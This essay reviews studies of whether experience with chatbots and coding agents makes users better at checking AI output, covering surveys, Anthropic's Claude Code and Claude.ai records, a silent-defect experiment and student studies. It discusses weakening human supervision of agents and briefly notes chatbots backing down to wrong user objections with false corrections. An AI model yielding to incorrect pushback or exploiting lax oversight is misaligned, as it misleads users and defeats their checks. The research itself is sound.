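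People who were very familiar with AI were more likely both to trust it and to expect it to make mistakes often. One person can reasonably hold both views. Someone who sees an error in one of every twenty answers may call that often and still find the results trustworthy overall. Errors can also be confined to particular tasks, so a person who rewrites emails with a chatbot every day and has caught it inventing references has good reason to give both answers.

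But the figures could arise even if nobody held both views. Suppose that among 100 unfamiliar people, 20 have high trust, a different 20 expect frequent mistakes, and 60 hold neither view. Applying the two odds ratios to these invented numbers gives about 37 trusting people and 40 who expect frequent mistakes among 100 very familiar ones. That totals 77, so the two groups needn't overlap. Familiarity may give people firmer opinions, making some trusting and others wary. We would need to know how many people gave both answers to tell these explanations apart.

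### Do frequent users check more or less?

Surveys comparing frequent and infrequent users seem to contradict each other. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it an average trust rating of 3.43 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for the rest. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than those who didn't (3.06 against 3.35). When the researchers considered both factors together, frequent users had roughly three times the odds of giving a higher trust rating, while students who said they understood the models had less than half the odds of those who didn't.

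In interviews with four of the students, checking ChatGPT's output had lowered one student's trust and raised another's, opposite changes that an average can hide. Ishaan, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, was beginning to trust ChatGPT for gathering information until he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. Tom, who studied computer science, came to trust it more because the outputs he verified were "accurate or close enough".

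That survey measured trust, so it can't show whether frequent users check less. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) found signs that they check more. The paper introduced a 13-item questionnaire about how people think when using AI, including questions on verifying its answers. Among 290 American adults, more frequent AI users said they verified more, but the correlation was a modest .23, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. Frequent users were also more eager to understand how AI works, but they weren't clearly more inclined to reflect on its wider effects.

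The questionnaire measures more than how people like to describe themselves. Scores were unrelated to a measure of the wish to make a good impression. In a separate experiment, 191 people judged whether 12 statements from a chatbot were true, and those who scored one point higher on the five-point scale judged about seven percentage points more of them correctly. Part of this difference may reflect decisiveness, since Lau and colleagues counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. The link between scores and frequent use was found in a different group of people, so these results don't show that frequent users judge answers better.

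By contrast, Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed and interviewed 666 people and found that those who used AI tools more often showed weaker critical thinking. Gerlich attributes this largely to cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to a tool. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* that the pattern was especially strong among younger people. Gerlich's *Correction*, published in September 2025, concerns an error in one of the paper's tables, so the corrected version is the better source for its figures.

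Differences in how people work with AI might explain some of the disagreement. In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) asked 891 college students, 645 in the United States and 246 in Türkiye, whether they had thought critically while using AI on an academic task. They excluded anyone who said yes but didn't name a way they had done so. They also measured familiarity, meaning practical skill at finding and organising information with AI.

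Familiarity had no significant direct link with critical thinking. It was linked only through two habits: dividing and coordinating work with the AI, and substantially reworking its output. Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives the size of these indirect links:

through dividing the work: 0.636 × 0.230 ≈ 0.15

through reworking the output: 0.367 × 0.175 ≈ 0.06

On this account, practice is associated with critical thinking only in people who have also developed one of these habits. The link from familiarity to dividing the work was stronger among the American students than among the Turkish ones. But the students answered all the questions at one time, and Akgun and Toker assumed the order of events. Students who already liked to rework drafts may have become more familiar with AI because they spent longer on each draft.

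They also reused Lee and colleagues' three questions about confidence, but asked about AI work in general instead of a particular task. With this wording, the answers were similar enough for the researchers to combine them into one score, which correlated only weakly with critical thinking (.08). The weak correlation is unsurprising because the three coefficients in Lee and colleagues' model differ in sign and nearly cancel, so a combined score would hide even strong effects. The wording of the questions can therefore determine whether confidence appears to matter.

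### How surveys can disagree without anyone being wrong

These studies compared different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Measure of experience | What it was compared with | More experienced people had |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* | Frequency of use | Trust in ChatGPT | More trust |
| Lau and colleagues | Frequency of use | Self-reported verification | More verification |
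| Gerlich | Frequency of use | Critical thinking ability | Weaker ability |
| Akgun and Toker | Practical familiarity | Critical thinking on a task | Slightly more, through two habits |
| Kelley and colleagues | Use or non-use | Belief in frequent mistakes | No clear difference |

Trust and checking are only loosely connected, so frequent users could trust chatbots more and also check their answers more. Someone who is generally a weak critical thinker could still look up every reference a chatbot gives.

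Even asking people how often they check can mislead, because they may think of the number of checks they make when the share of answers they check matters more. Suppose a daily user asks 200 questions a month and checks 20 of the answers, while an occasional user asks four and checks two. The daily user makes ten times as many checks and will probably say that they check often, but they check only 10% of answers, compared with 50% for the occasional user.

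The habit of checking could also lead people to use chatbots more. Suppose that 60 of 100 careful people become daily users because they can catch the errors, while only 40 of 100 careless people do. Then 60% of daily users will be careful, compared with 40% of everyone else. A survey would find that daily users check more, even if using chatbots had not changed anyone's habits. Some checking also counts as use, since people often verify an answer by asking the chatbot a follow-up question or trying another chatbot. The same reasoning applies to Gerlich's finding, because people who find analysis tiring have more reason to hand it to a machine.

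Other differences between people can also create a link between frequent use and checking. Frequent users are more likely to use AI for work, where mistakes have consequences, and several of Kelley and colleagues' respondents gave that as their reason for checking. High scorers on Lau and colleagues' questionnaire were also more outgoing, more cheerful and more attached to AI, so general enthusiasm might explain part of the link.

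Gillespie and colleagues' *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, people had become less trusting of AI even as more of them used it. Surveys of software developers show a similar trend. Frequent users could still be the most trusting people in any one year, because people who are more sceptical start using AI as adoption spreads, and news about AI can lower everyone's trust, however much they use it.

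In the same survey, about two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and more than half said it had led to mistakes in their work. This is compatible with 75% of Kelley and colleagues' respondents checking at least sometimes, because the same person can check some answers and not others.

### What users say about themselves

A May 2026 poll of American adults found the same mixture of habits. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports the results for Elon University, based on 1,505 adults, including 1,163 who use chatbots or other language models. Among these users, 66% said they cross-check answers against sources other than language models, 46% said they compare answers from several models, and 73% said they follow AI recommendations at least sometimes. At least 39% therefore said they both follow recommendations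 and cross-check against other sources. That would be sensible if they followed only the recommendations that passed a check, but the poll can't show whether they did.

About half of users (51%) said they had stopped using a particular chatbot because it performed badly. Leaving is an effective response to errors, and users can do it without knowing where a chatbot fails, as long as another one seems better. It also creates survivorship bias in surveys of one product's long-standing users.

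Users had mixed views of how AI affected their own thinking. About half (51%) felt at least some of the time that using AI was lazy or an easy shortcut, and 39% said they were becoming too dependent on it for answers. But 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking, and only 8% said it had made it worse. People were much more pessimistic about others: 55% of all adults weren't confident that other people would keep the ability to think critically and evaluate information, and 15% were confident. Some of this gap may arise because users were asked about their own thinking in the present, while the question about others concerned the future. People may also easily imagine others accepting wrong answers but be unable to remember the ones they accepted themselves without noticing.

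## What usage records show as users gain experience

Surveys rely on users' own reports of how they check answers, whereas the companies that run chatbots have records of what users asked for, what they approved and when they stopped the system. Most of the published figures comparing newer and longer-term users come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic sells the products it studies, and outsiders can't read the conversations behind its figures.

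### More freedom for the agent, and more interruptions

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, is an agent, an AI system that can use tools to take actions. If a user asks it to fix a bug, it reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. That stretch of work is one turn. In early 2026, users had to approve each action by default, but they could switch on automatic approval.

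Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which came out in February, compares users by the number of sessions they have had.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so none had used the product for more than about five months. Users had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. The most experienced users in the comparison are therefore very heavy users rather than people with years of practice. Anyone who gave up after 20 sessions appears only at the low end of the experience scale.

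Some of the rise in automatic approval may have little to do with trust. Anthropic points out that new users start with manual approval and may change the setting once they know the product. A programmer who wanted automatic approval from the first day but took a month to find the setting would add to the trend without having learned anything about where the agent fails.

### Better supervision or less of it?

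Anthropic reads the figures as a change of strategy. New users inspect each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with "more honed instincts" about when to do so. Many experienced users say they want this kind of selective supervision. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them and found that 11 preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened.

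A more worrying interpretation is that users have stopped reviewing each step and that interruptions don't make up for it. Users can interrupt only if they are watching and something looks wrong, so they won't catch a wrong formula in a file they never open. In the *Hedwig* survey, the most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21 respondents, was subtle bugs that pass review.

The number of interruptions is also a poor measure of how many errors users catch. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. The company didn't break these reasons down by experience. It acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions even if their judgement hadn't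 improved.

A rough calculation suggests that the move to automatic approval can't easily explain the whole rise. Let m be the share of turns that users interrupt when they approve actions by hand, and a the share when approval is automatic. If neither rate changes with experience and sessions of both kinds have equally many turns,

0.8m + 0.2a = 5%

0.6m + 0.4a = 9%

which gives m = 1% and a = 21%. Users would have to interrupt 21 times as often under automatic approval. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so harder tasks or a greater readiness to step in probably played some part.

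But counting interruptions by turn may also exaggerate how closely experienced users supervise. Suppose a new user's turn contains ten actions and an experienced user's contains twenty. The new user would then interrupt once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 222. The experienced user would interrupt slightly less often per action, while also approving far fewer actions by hand.

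To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to know which turns contained errors. The table shows two invented groups of experienced users. Each group has 1,000 turns, 100 of which contain a serious error, and interrupts 90 times. As before, h is the share of faulty turns that users flag, here by interrupting, and f is the share of sound turns they flag.

| | Interruptions of faulty turns | Interruptions of sound turns | h | f | AUC |
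|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who notice trouble | 60 | 30 | 60% | 3% | 0.78 |
| Users who interrupt at random | 9 | 81 | 9% | 9% | 0.50 |

Anthropic's charts would look the same for both groups, with interruptions in 9% of turns.

A proper study would also count errors that users fixed later, since it can be sensible to let an agent finish and then run tests. Researchers could give new and experienced users the same tasks and measure what share of the agent's errors remained in the finished work. If experienced users missed no more errors and took less time, selective supervision would be working. If they missed more, giving up step-by-step review would have made their work less accurate, though they might still consider the time saved worth it.

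The number of interventions means little by itself. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic employees' interventions in Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while success on their hardest tasks doubled, according to Claude's classification of the sessions. Anthropic treats both this fall and the rise in interruptions among experienced customers as good signs. Both interpretations could be right, because better models need less correction, but a reader who didn't know whether the work was correct could just as plausibly attribute either change to carelessness.

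### Habituation to approval requests

Users who stop approving each step may not give up much protection. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests, which may be reasonable if nearly all of them were safe. But Anthropic also had paid testers work through a coding session that included one request to run a plainly dangerous command. About 17% rejected it when it came early in the session, and only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests. This resembles automation complacency, although it set in within one session and the testers weren't risking their own projects. Poor results for human reviewers also helped Anthropic's case for a new default that spares users most such requests.

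### An experiment that counted the missed errors

An independent experiment fills some of the gaps in the company's records. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed a supplied set of checks, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but was not caught by the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

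The users fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants who had more experience with AI agents were no better at finding the defects. Programming skill did help, with self-described beginners in Python fixing 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. The study found no evidence that people who delegate often get better at judging when to step in, though with only 36 participants it could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience with agents.

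The researchers also traced where the checking went wrong. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but in 23 cases the extra checking was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its work. In one task, the agent's code added up a club member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the example wouldn't necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realize what it meant.

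A company that counted only how often users ran or questioned the code would have judged nearly all of these participants diligent. A log might easily miss the clearest signs of good supervision. People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, and they spent more of that time not typing (62% compared with 43%). They may have been reading the code or thinking about the requirements. In an ordinary log, such a pause looks the same as time away from the computer.

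After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and in the second half they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. So feedback improved their checking without making their confidence a better guide to whether the work was right. One participant had concluded that the questions might contain traps. Because that suspicion is as much about experiments as about coding agents, this kind of improvement might not last once the person is back at work.

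A smaller result suggests that caution can fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, since the second group had only six people. If the finding holds up, it matters for everyday use, where an error is usually followed by several good results.

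### Long-standing users have more successful chats

Records from Claude.ai, Anthropic's ordinary chatbot, cover much longer periods of use. The March Economic Index report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), analysed one million Claude.ai conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026. Conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely to succeed than everyone else's.

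Differences in the types of task explain at most part of long-standing users' advantage. To account for the possibility that these users bring easier tasks, the company compared people within narrow categories, such as financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, and the gap shrank to about three points. The gap was about four points when the company also accounted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

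Success here means that Claude read the conversation and judged it successful. Anthropic (2026) introduced this kind of measure in an earlier Economic Index report, published in January, by having the model answer set questions about anonymised transcripts. It does not measure what the user believed. Suppose a person's success rate rises from 70% to 75% over six months, while the share of answers they expect to be right rises from 75% to 90%. They get more out of the chatbot, but their bias has grown from 5 points to 15.

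The success rate might favour careless users in some cases. A user who spots an invented figure and complains leaves a visible failure in the transcript. If another user thanks the chatbot for the same figure, a model rating the transcript may also miss the error and record a success. Nobody knows how often this happens, but it means a higher success rate isn't a reliable measure of how well users detect errors.

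Long-standing users were also more likely to refine their work with Claude over several exchanges and less likely to hand over a whole task. In Claude Code, by contrast, experienced users gave the agent more freedom. The two products attract different work, and Anthropic reports that coding has been moving from the chatbot to more automated tools. People who like to delegate may have moved with it, which would leave the chatbot with long-standing users who prefer to stay involved, even if nobody changed their habits.

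### Separating practice from sign-up date

Anthropic suggests that long-standing users may have learned by doing, but it also says that early adopters may have been different from the start. A single week of data can't settle this, for a mathematical reason. Let t be the date of the conversation, s the date on which the user signed up, and T the user's tenure, all measured in months. Then T = t − s. Suppose that each month of practice adds b points to the success rate, and that people who sign up one month later differ by c points from the beginning. Then

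success = k + bT + cs

where k is a constant. In a single week t hardly varies, so s = t − T can replace the sign-up date:

success = (k + ct) + (b − c)T

Researchers can estimate only the difference b − c from the data. If success rises by one point for each month of tenure, practice may add a point a month (b = 1, c = 0), or practice may add nothing and each month's newcomers may start a point lower than the previous month's (b = 0, c = −1). A larger sample from the same week would make the estimate of b − c more precise but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

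There is good reason to think newcomers differ from long-standing users. In the same report, people who had joined a year earlier used Claude for personal matters in 38% of their conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. Long-standing users more often asked for help with AI research or revising manuscripts, and newer ones with haikus or sports scores. The company's controls account for differences that show up in the type of task, but they can't account for patience, education or earlier experience with other chatbots, any of which might help one person do better than another on the same financial analysis.

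Repeating the survey every month would help by letting researchers follow everyone who joined in August, which keeps the sign-up date fixed. But the company would also release better models over those months. If better models add d points a month, the group's success will rise by b + d points a month, and the researchers still won't know how much of that rise came from practice. They would need a period in which the model stayed the same, or an experiment in which users at different stages worked with the same version.

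Survivorship adds to the problem. Suppose that 100 people sign up, half of whom have successful conversations 80% of the time and half 60% of the time, so that the average is 70%. Six months later, 40 of the first group and 13 of the second still use the chatbot. If they all use it equally often, the average success rate is now

(40 × 80% + 13 × 60%) / 53 ≈ 75%

This five-point rise matches the raw gap in Anthropic's data, even though no user has improved. The people who left might have been poor at writing requests or had tasks that Claude does badly. Some may even have left because they noticed its errors. Half of the users in Rainie and Anderson's poll had abandoned a chatbot because it performed badly.

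For a later Economic Index report, Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions from May and June 2026. These data would have allowed a closer look at experience, but the report didn't repeat the March comparison and used tenure only as a control when examining how people felt about their job prospects. About 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and people who delegated heavily were about as likely to say so as those who didn't. These answers are self-assessments, and Anthropic accepts that they don't rule out a loss of skill. The survey also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, which again excludes many people who had lost interest.

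### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

Knowing the subject might matter more than months of use. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each session and rated the user's expertise in that task on a five-point scale. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she told the agent which rules a reconciliation script must follow and caught a case it mishandled. An experienced engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner.

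The strictest measure of success required hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user's explicit confirmation. The table gives rates adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, and other differences between sessions.

| | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Success with hard evidence | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
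| Troubled sessions abandoned with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery. Experts also recovered from trouble more often, with 15% of their troubled sessions ending in success backed by hard evidence, compared with 4% for novices.

This result is less useful because Claude judged expertise partly from the session itself, by what users asked it to verify and by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. A user who spots a mistake looks more expert, and the correction itself may make the session succeed. Some of the link between expertise and success could come from this overlap. Testing users' knowledge separately before the session would avoid the overlap.

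The report also can't show whether people become experts through use. Its 400,000 sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, and each rating applies to a single task, so the same person could be rated a novice on one task and an expert on the next. The company didn't observe what happened to the code afterwards either. Code can pass its tests and still be wrong, as with the silent defects that Dissanayake and colleagues described.

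Both studies nevertheless suggest that a user's knowledge of the work matters more than familiarity with the tool. They differ on which knowledge matters. In the experiment, skill in Python helped people find defects. In Anthropic's sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had hard evidence of success 34% of the time, only slightly more often than everyone else (29%). One explanation is that finding a hidden defect requires reading the code or designing a good test, while getting a script that appears to do its job mostly requires a clear idea of the job.

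Experts may be better at judging each piece of work, but they also have more of it to check after each instruction. In typical novice sessions, each instruction led to about five actions and 600 words of output from Claude, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

### Fewer questions about finished work

People also seem to question Claude less when its output looks complete. The AI Fluency Index (Anthropic, 2026) looked for 11 kinds of behaviour in 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January. About 12% of the conversations produced an artifact, the company's term for an output such as a document, program or interactive tool. The table shows how these conversations differed from the rest.

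| What the user did | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specified a format | +14.5 points |
| Checked facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioned the reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 points |

Users gave more instructions at the start and raised fewer doubts afterwards. They may have raised fewer doubts because a polished report looks as though someone has already checked it. The company offers two other plausible explanations. Many artifacts, such as the layout of a web page, contain few facts to check, and people usually test a program by running it outside the chat, where the conversation doesn't record it. A lawyer who reviewed a printed draft contract by hand would also be counted as not having checked it.

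The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out people who took the first answer and stopped there. Some of them had no need to check, and some were probably the least careful users. Within the sample, people who refined their work over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as those who didn't, partly because longer conversations give users more chances to object.

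The index doesn't compare new users with experienced ones, although Anthropic says it plans to. If experienced users produce more artifacts, such as documents and programs, they might appear to check less for that reason alone, but the effect would be small. Raising the share of conversations with artifacts from 10% to 30% would lower the overall rate of fact-checking by about 0.7 percentage points (0.2 × 3.7). A larger drop among experienced users would need another explanation.

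### What independent researchers can see

Researchers can check some of the company's claims against public records. For *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish them. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and most of the rest used rival products such as Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers could read what the programmers wrote and see which of the agent's lines ended up in the saved code.

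In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. Far more often, they waited until the agent had finished and then sent a correction, a rejection or a report that something was broken. They did this on about 46% of turns, based on a language model's labels of the messages. Researchers who count only interruptions therefore miss most of the visible supervision. They could also mistake a change in timing for a change in vigilance, if experienced users merely object sooner.

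The public sessions also cast doubt on Anthropic's reassuring finding that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In those sessions, it asked on only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted. The two groups of users and the ways of counting may differ, but users who rely on the agent to ask when it is unsure could be mistaken.

There is some evidence that users interrupt agents selectively. Of the interrupted turns, 14.7% ended just as the agent moved from a finished plan to carrying it out, although that step made up only 0.1% of its actions. Stopping a bad plan before the agent writes any code is an efficient way to supervise. But the agent has also just shown the user something to read at that point, so users may be interrupting because the pause is convenient more than because they sense danger.

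Over the eight months of the study, programmers left more of the coding to agents. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the saved code, which the researchers call vibe coding, rose from under 20% to over 50%. The rate of interruptions stayed about the same. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in vibe coding sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where people and agents both contributed. As Baumann and colleagues note, this could mean better output or less scrutiny.

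The security results suggest that programmers scrutinised code less when they left more of the work to an agent, though they don't prove it. A program that scans code for weaknesses found 0.47 new ones per thousand lines in vibe-coded work, where people left the coding entirely to an agent, compared with 0.15 in shared work and 0.12 when people wrote all the code. These weaknesses got past whatever checking the programmers did, so they are the closest thing to a count of missed errors in real work. But vibe-coded projects may be riskier kinds of software, and a scanner can raise false alarms.

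The researchers didn't compare programmers by tenure. Their sample also has survivorship bias, because sessions in which someone abandoned the agent's work entirely never entered the public record. About 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the recording tool, whose staff presumably know coding agents unusually well.

Anthropic has also begun to let outsiders study its private records. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic had no right to block unwelcome findings. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output before using it. People who adapt a text have read it, but they may still miss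 factual errors, such as a false date.

The pilot couldn't show how anyone's habits changed, because outside researchers received only Claude's summaries of groups of conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that each study used its own random sample and period, which helps protect privacy by making it harder to link one person's conversations across studies. This also prevents researchers from seeing whether a user who trusted an invented reference checked the next one. The appendix also warns that if Claude is required to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one whether or not it matters, so researchers can't simply ask it to list the errors users missed. To follow individuals, researchers have to recruit them and ask for their chats, as some have done with students.

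## Students followed over weeks and months

Students are easier to follow than most chatbot users because they come back to the same course every week, do the same tasks and have their work marked. One-time surveys have found that students who often use ChatGPT trust it more, but they don't show whether the use or the trust came first. Over a term, researchers can watch trust and habits change, and can use the marks to get some idea of who was right to trust or distrust the chatbot.

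### What students' chats show over a term

Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 ChatGPT messages, dated December 2022 to January 2024, that 36 undergraduates donated from their own accounts. They looked at how events in one week related to a student's use of ChatGPT in the next, and what kinds of exchange came before a student stopped using it.

Students were more likely to come back after using ChatGPT for well-defined tasks, such as writing code or answering multiple-choice questions. But an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor of greater use the following week. Ammari and colleagues suggest that students find it rewarding when the chatbot admits and corrects a mistake.

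A chatbot's apology often means that the student has objected to something, so these may be students who notice errors and keep using the chatbot anyway. But an apology is weak evidence that the next answer is right. Chatbots also tend to back down when users are wrong, so a student who objects to a correct answer may get an apology and a false correction.

Students who revised their prompts, asked for clarification or showed frustration were more likely to stop using ChatGPT. This survivorship bias could make long-standing users look less critical than newcomers. Students were also at least as likely to leave when ChatGPT said it couldn't do a task as when it made errors. That is unfortunate, because users can learn something from an honest refusal about where ChatGPT is likely to fail.

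These results are about continued use, which isn't the same as dependence. A student who uses ChatGPT every week may be unable to manage without it, or may have learned what it does well.

*The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2025) is a larger collection, drawn from one artificial intelligence course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It covers 203 students over two semesters, with different students in each. The students could use a copy of ChatGPT without restrictions on seven programming assignments, and they sent it 16,851 messages. A language model then sorted the messages by purpose.

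Students asked the chatbot to verify something, such as code or a report, in only 647 messages (about 4%). That is about three per student over the semester. The count is a weak measure of how much they checked, since they could also test their programs outside the chat. The labels are also rough, because the model and the human judges agreed only moderately.

McNichols and colleagues report no trend in verification over the term. The share of verification messages was 4.3% in the first semester and 3.5% in the second, but the two semesters had different students.

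Even a clear trend within a semester would be hard to interpret. *What the submission does not show* (2026), a study of students' mathematical work with chatbots, points out that researchers who watch a single session can't tell whether a student's way of prompting comes from the student or the task. A term-long record contains more tasks, but everyone does them in the same order. If students verify more on the last assignment than on the first, they may have learned to be careful, or the last assignment may simply need more checking. Giving half the class the assignments in a different order would help separate these explanations.

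Two smaller studies report improvement over a course. *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* (2026) divided 23 students by how much of their submitted work involved a language model. Sixteen used one for about 5–33% of their submissions and seven for more than half. The lighter users did 7 to 8% better on the three midterm exams. Students who more often did much of the work themselves also did better than those who more often left it to the model, especially on the first midterm (a 10% difference). The study concludes that most students then seemed to "calibrate" their use to suit their learning. This differs from calibrated trust, because students can learn to write their own first drafts without getting better at spotting the model's mistakes.

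In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025), students gave their own improvement at writing prompts over a semester a median rating of 9 out of 10, though only seven of the 12 students answered that survey. Better prompts may well produce better answers, but they don't necessarily help a student recognise the bad answers that remain.

### Trust after a lecture and a ten-day project

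Chat logs rarely show what students believe about the answers. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) directly asked 71 students three times. The students were taking an advanced software engineering course at the University of California, San Diego. Half had never used GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code inside a programmer's editor.

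The students first rated their trust at the start of an 80-minute lecture. The instructor explained how language models work, gave a demonstration of Copilot that deliberately included some of its mistakes, and set the class a short task. The students rated their trust again at the end. They then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a real program of about 23,500 lines, and rated their trust a third time. The table shows how they said their trust had changed at each stage.

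| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49% | 34% | 17% |
| After the project | 39% | 24% | 37% |

After the project, the students were almost evenly split between gaining and losing trust. Of the 35 whose trust had risen after the lecture, 17 gained more during the project and 14 lost some. Shah and colleagues found a significant shift towards losing trust after longer use, although their test assumes that different people gave the two sets of answers.

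Shah and colleagues also say that trust rose on average throughout the study. That is true of most of the ratings, but it overstates the change. Agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" went from 2.96 to 3.15 out of 5 in two steps, neither of which was statistically significant. Most students' trust changed, but the rises and falls largely cancelled out.

Agreement with another statement, that students knew what Copilot would do next because they understood how it behaves, rose from 2.59 to 3.58 after the lecture alone. The explanation may have helped, but nobody asked the students to predict what Copilot would get right, so the increase could just as well reflect a feeling of understanding. The project was a harder test than the lecture, and more than a third of the class trusted Copilot less after it than before.

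After the project, students mostly explained changes in their trust by whether the code worked. Of those who gained trust, 57% mentioned correct code. Of those who lost it, 54% mentioned incorrect code, and 31% said Copilot couldn't find the right place in the program. One student gave Copilot the entire program and asked repeatedly which file controlled the right-click menu, but had to find the file without its help.

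Across the class, 37% of students said that Copilot needs a competent programmer who can do the parts it can't. This included 54% of those who lost trust and 29% of those who gained it. So students could recognize the same limits in Copilot and still either gain or lose trust, perhaps because they had started with different expectations. Among those whose trust stayed the same, 29% said that Copilot had performed as they expected.

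Prior experience made little difference. Trust rose during the project for 39% of students who had used Copilot before the study and 40% of those who hadn't.

The project gave students better feedback than most chatbot users get, because a new menu option either works or doesn't. It also limited survivorship bias, since students who disliked Copilot still had to finish the assignment with it. But Shah and colleagues measured only attitudes, not how often Copilot was right for each student, so they can't show whose trust became better calibrated. Students may also have seen the instructor's choice to teach the tool as an endorsement.

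Interviews in *LLMs Integration in Software Engineering Team Projects* (2024) show a similar mixture. Several students came to trust AI-written code more during a team project, while one had trusted it "much more" at the start. One student whose trust grew partly credited newer versions of ChatGPT. That student may have been right that ChatGPT had improved, yet become no better at judging its answers.

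### Confidence and accuracy over six months

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) measured confidence and accuracy three times over about six months at a campus of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany. The three waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants. In each wave, between 39% and 57% of participants were not students, and most of these were academic staff.

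The share of participants using AI every day rose from 52% to 64% and then to 96%. Participants' rating of its reliability rose from 4.1 to 4.9 on an eight-point scale.

In each wave, participants tried four mathematics problems and could ask ChatGPT for help. The easiest was to calculate 20% of 150, and another was about a right-angled triangle. The two hardest were to find the probability of drawing certain items one after the other and to work out how to make the largest profit within given limits. Those who used ChatGPT then said whether they thought the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. The table gives the results for the two hardest problems.

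| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability: thought the solution was correct | 92.9% | 78.9% | 88.2% |
| Probability: answers that were correct | 65.0% | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Difference | +27.9 points | +23.9 points | +21.5 points |
| Profit: thought the solution was correct | 63.6% | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| Profit: answers that were correct | 50.0% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| Difference | +13.6 points | +34.6 points | +46.0 points |

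On the profit problem, confidence rose by 30 points while accuracy stayed close to 50%. This is just what one would expect if people who use AI every day grow more trusting without getting better at checking. (One of the paper's summary tables gives the final accuracy as 13.0%, but 11 of the 23 answers were correct, which is 47.8%.)

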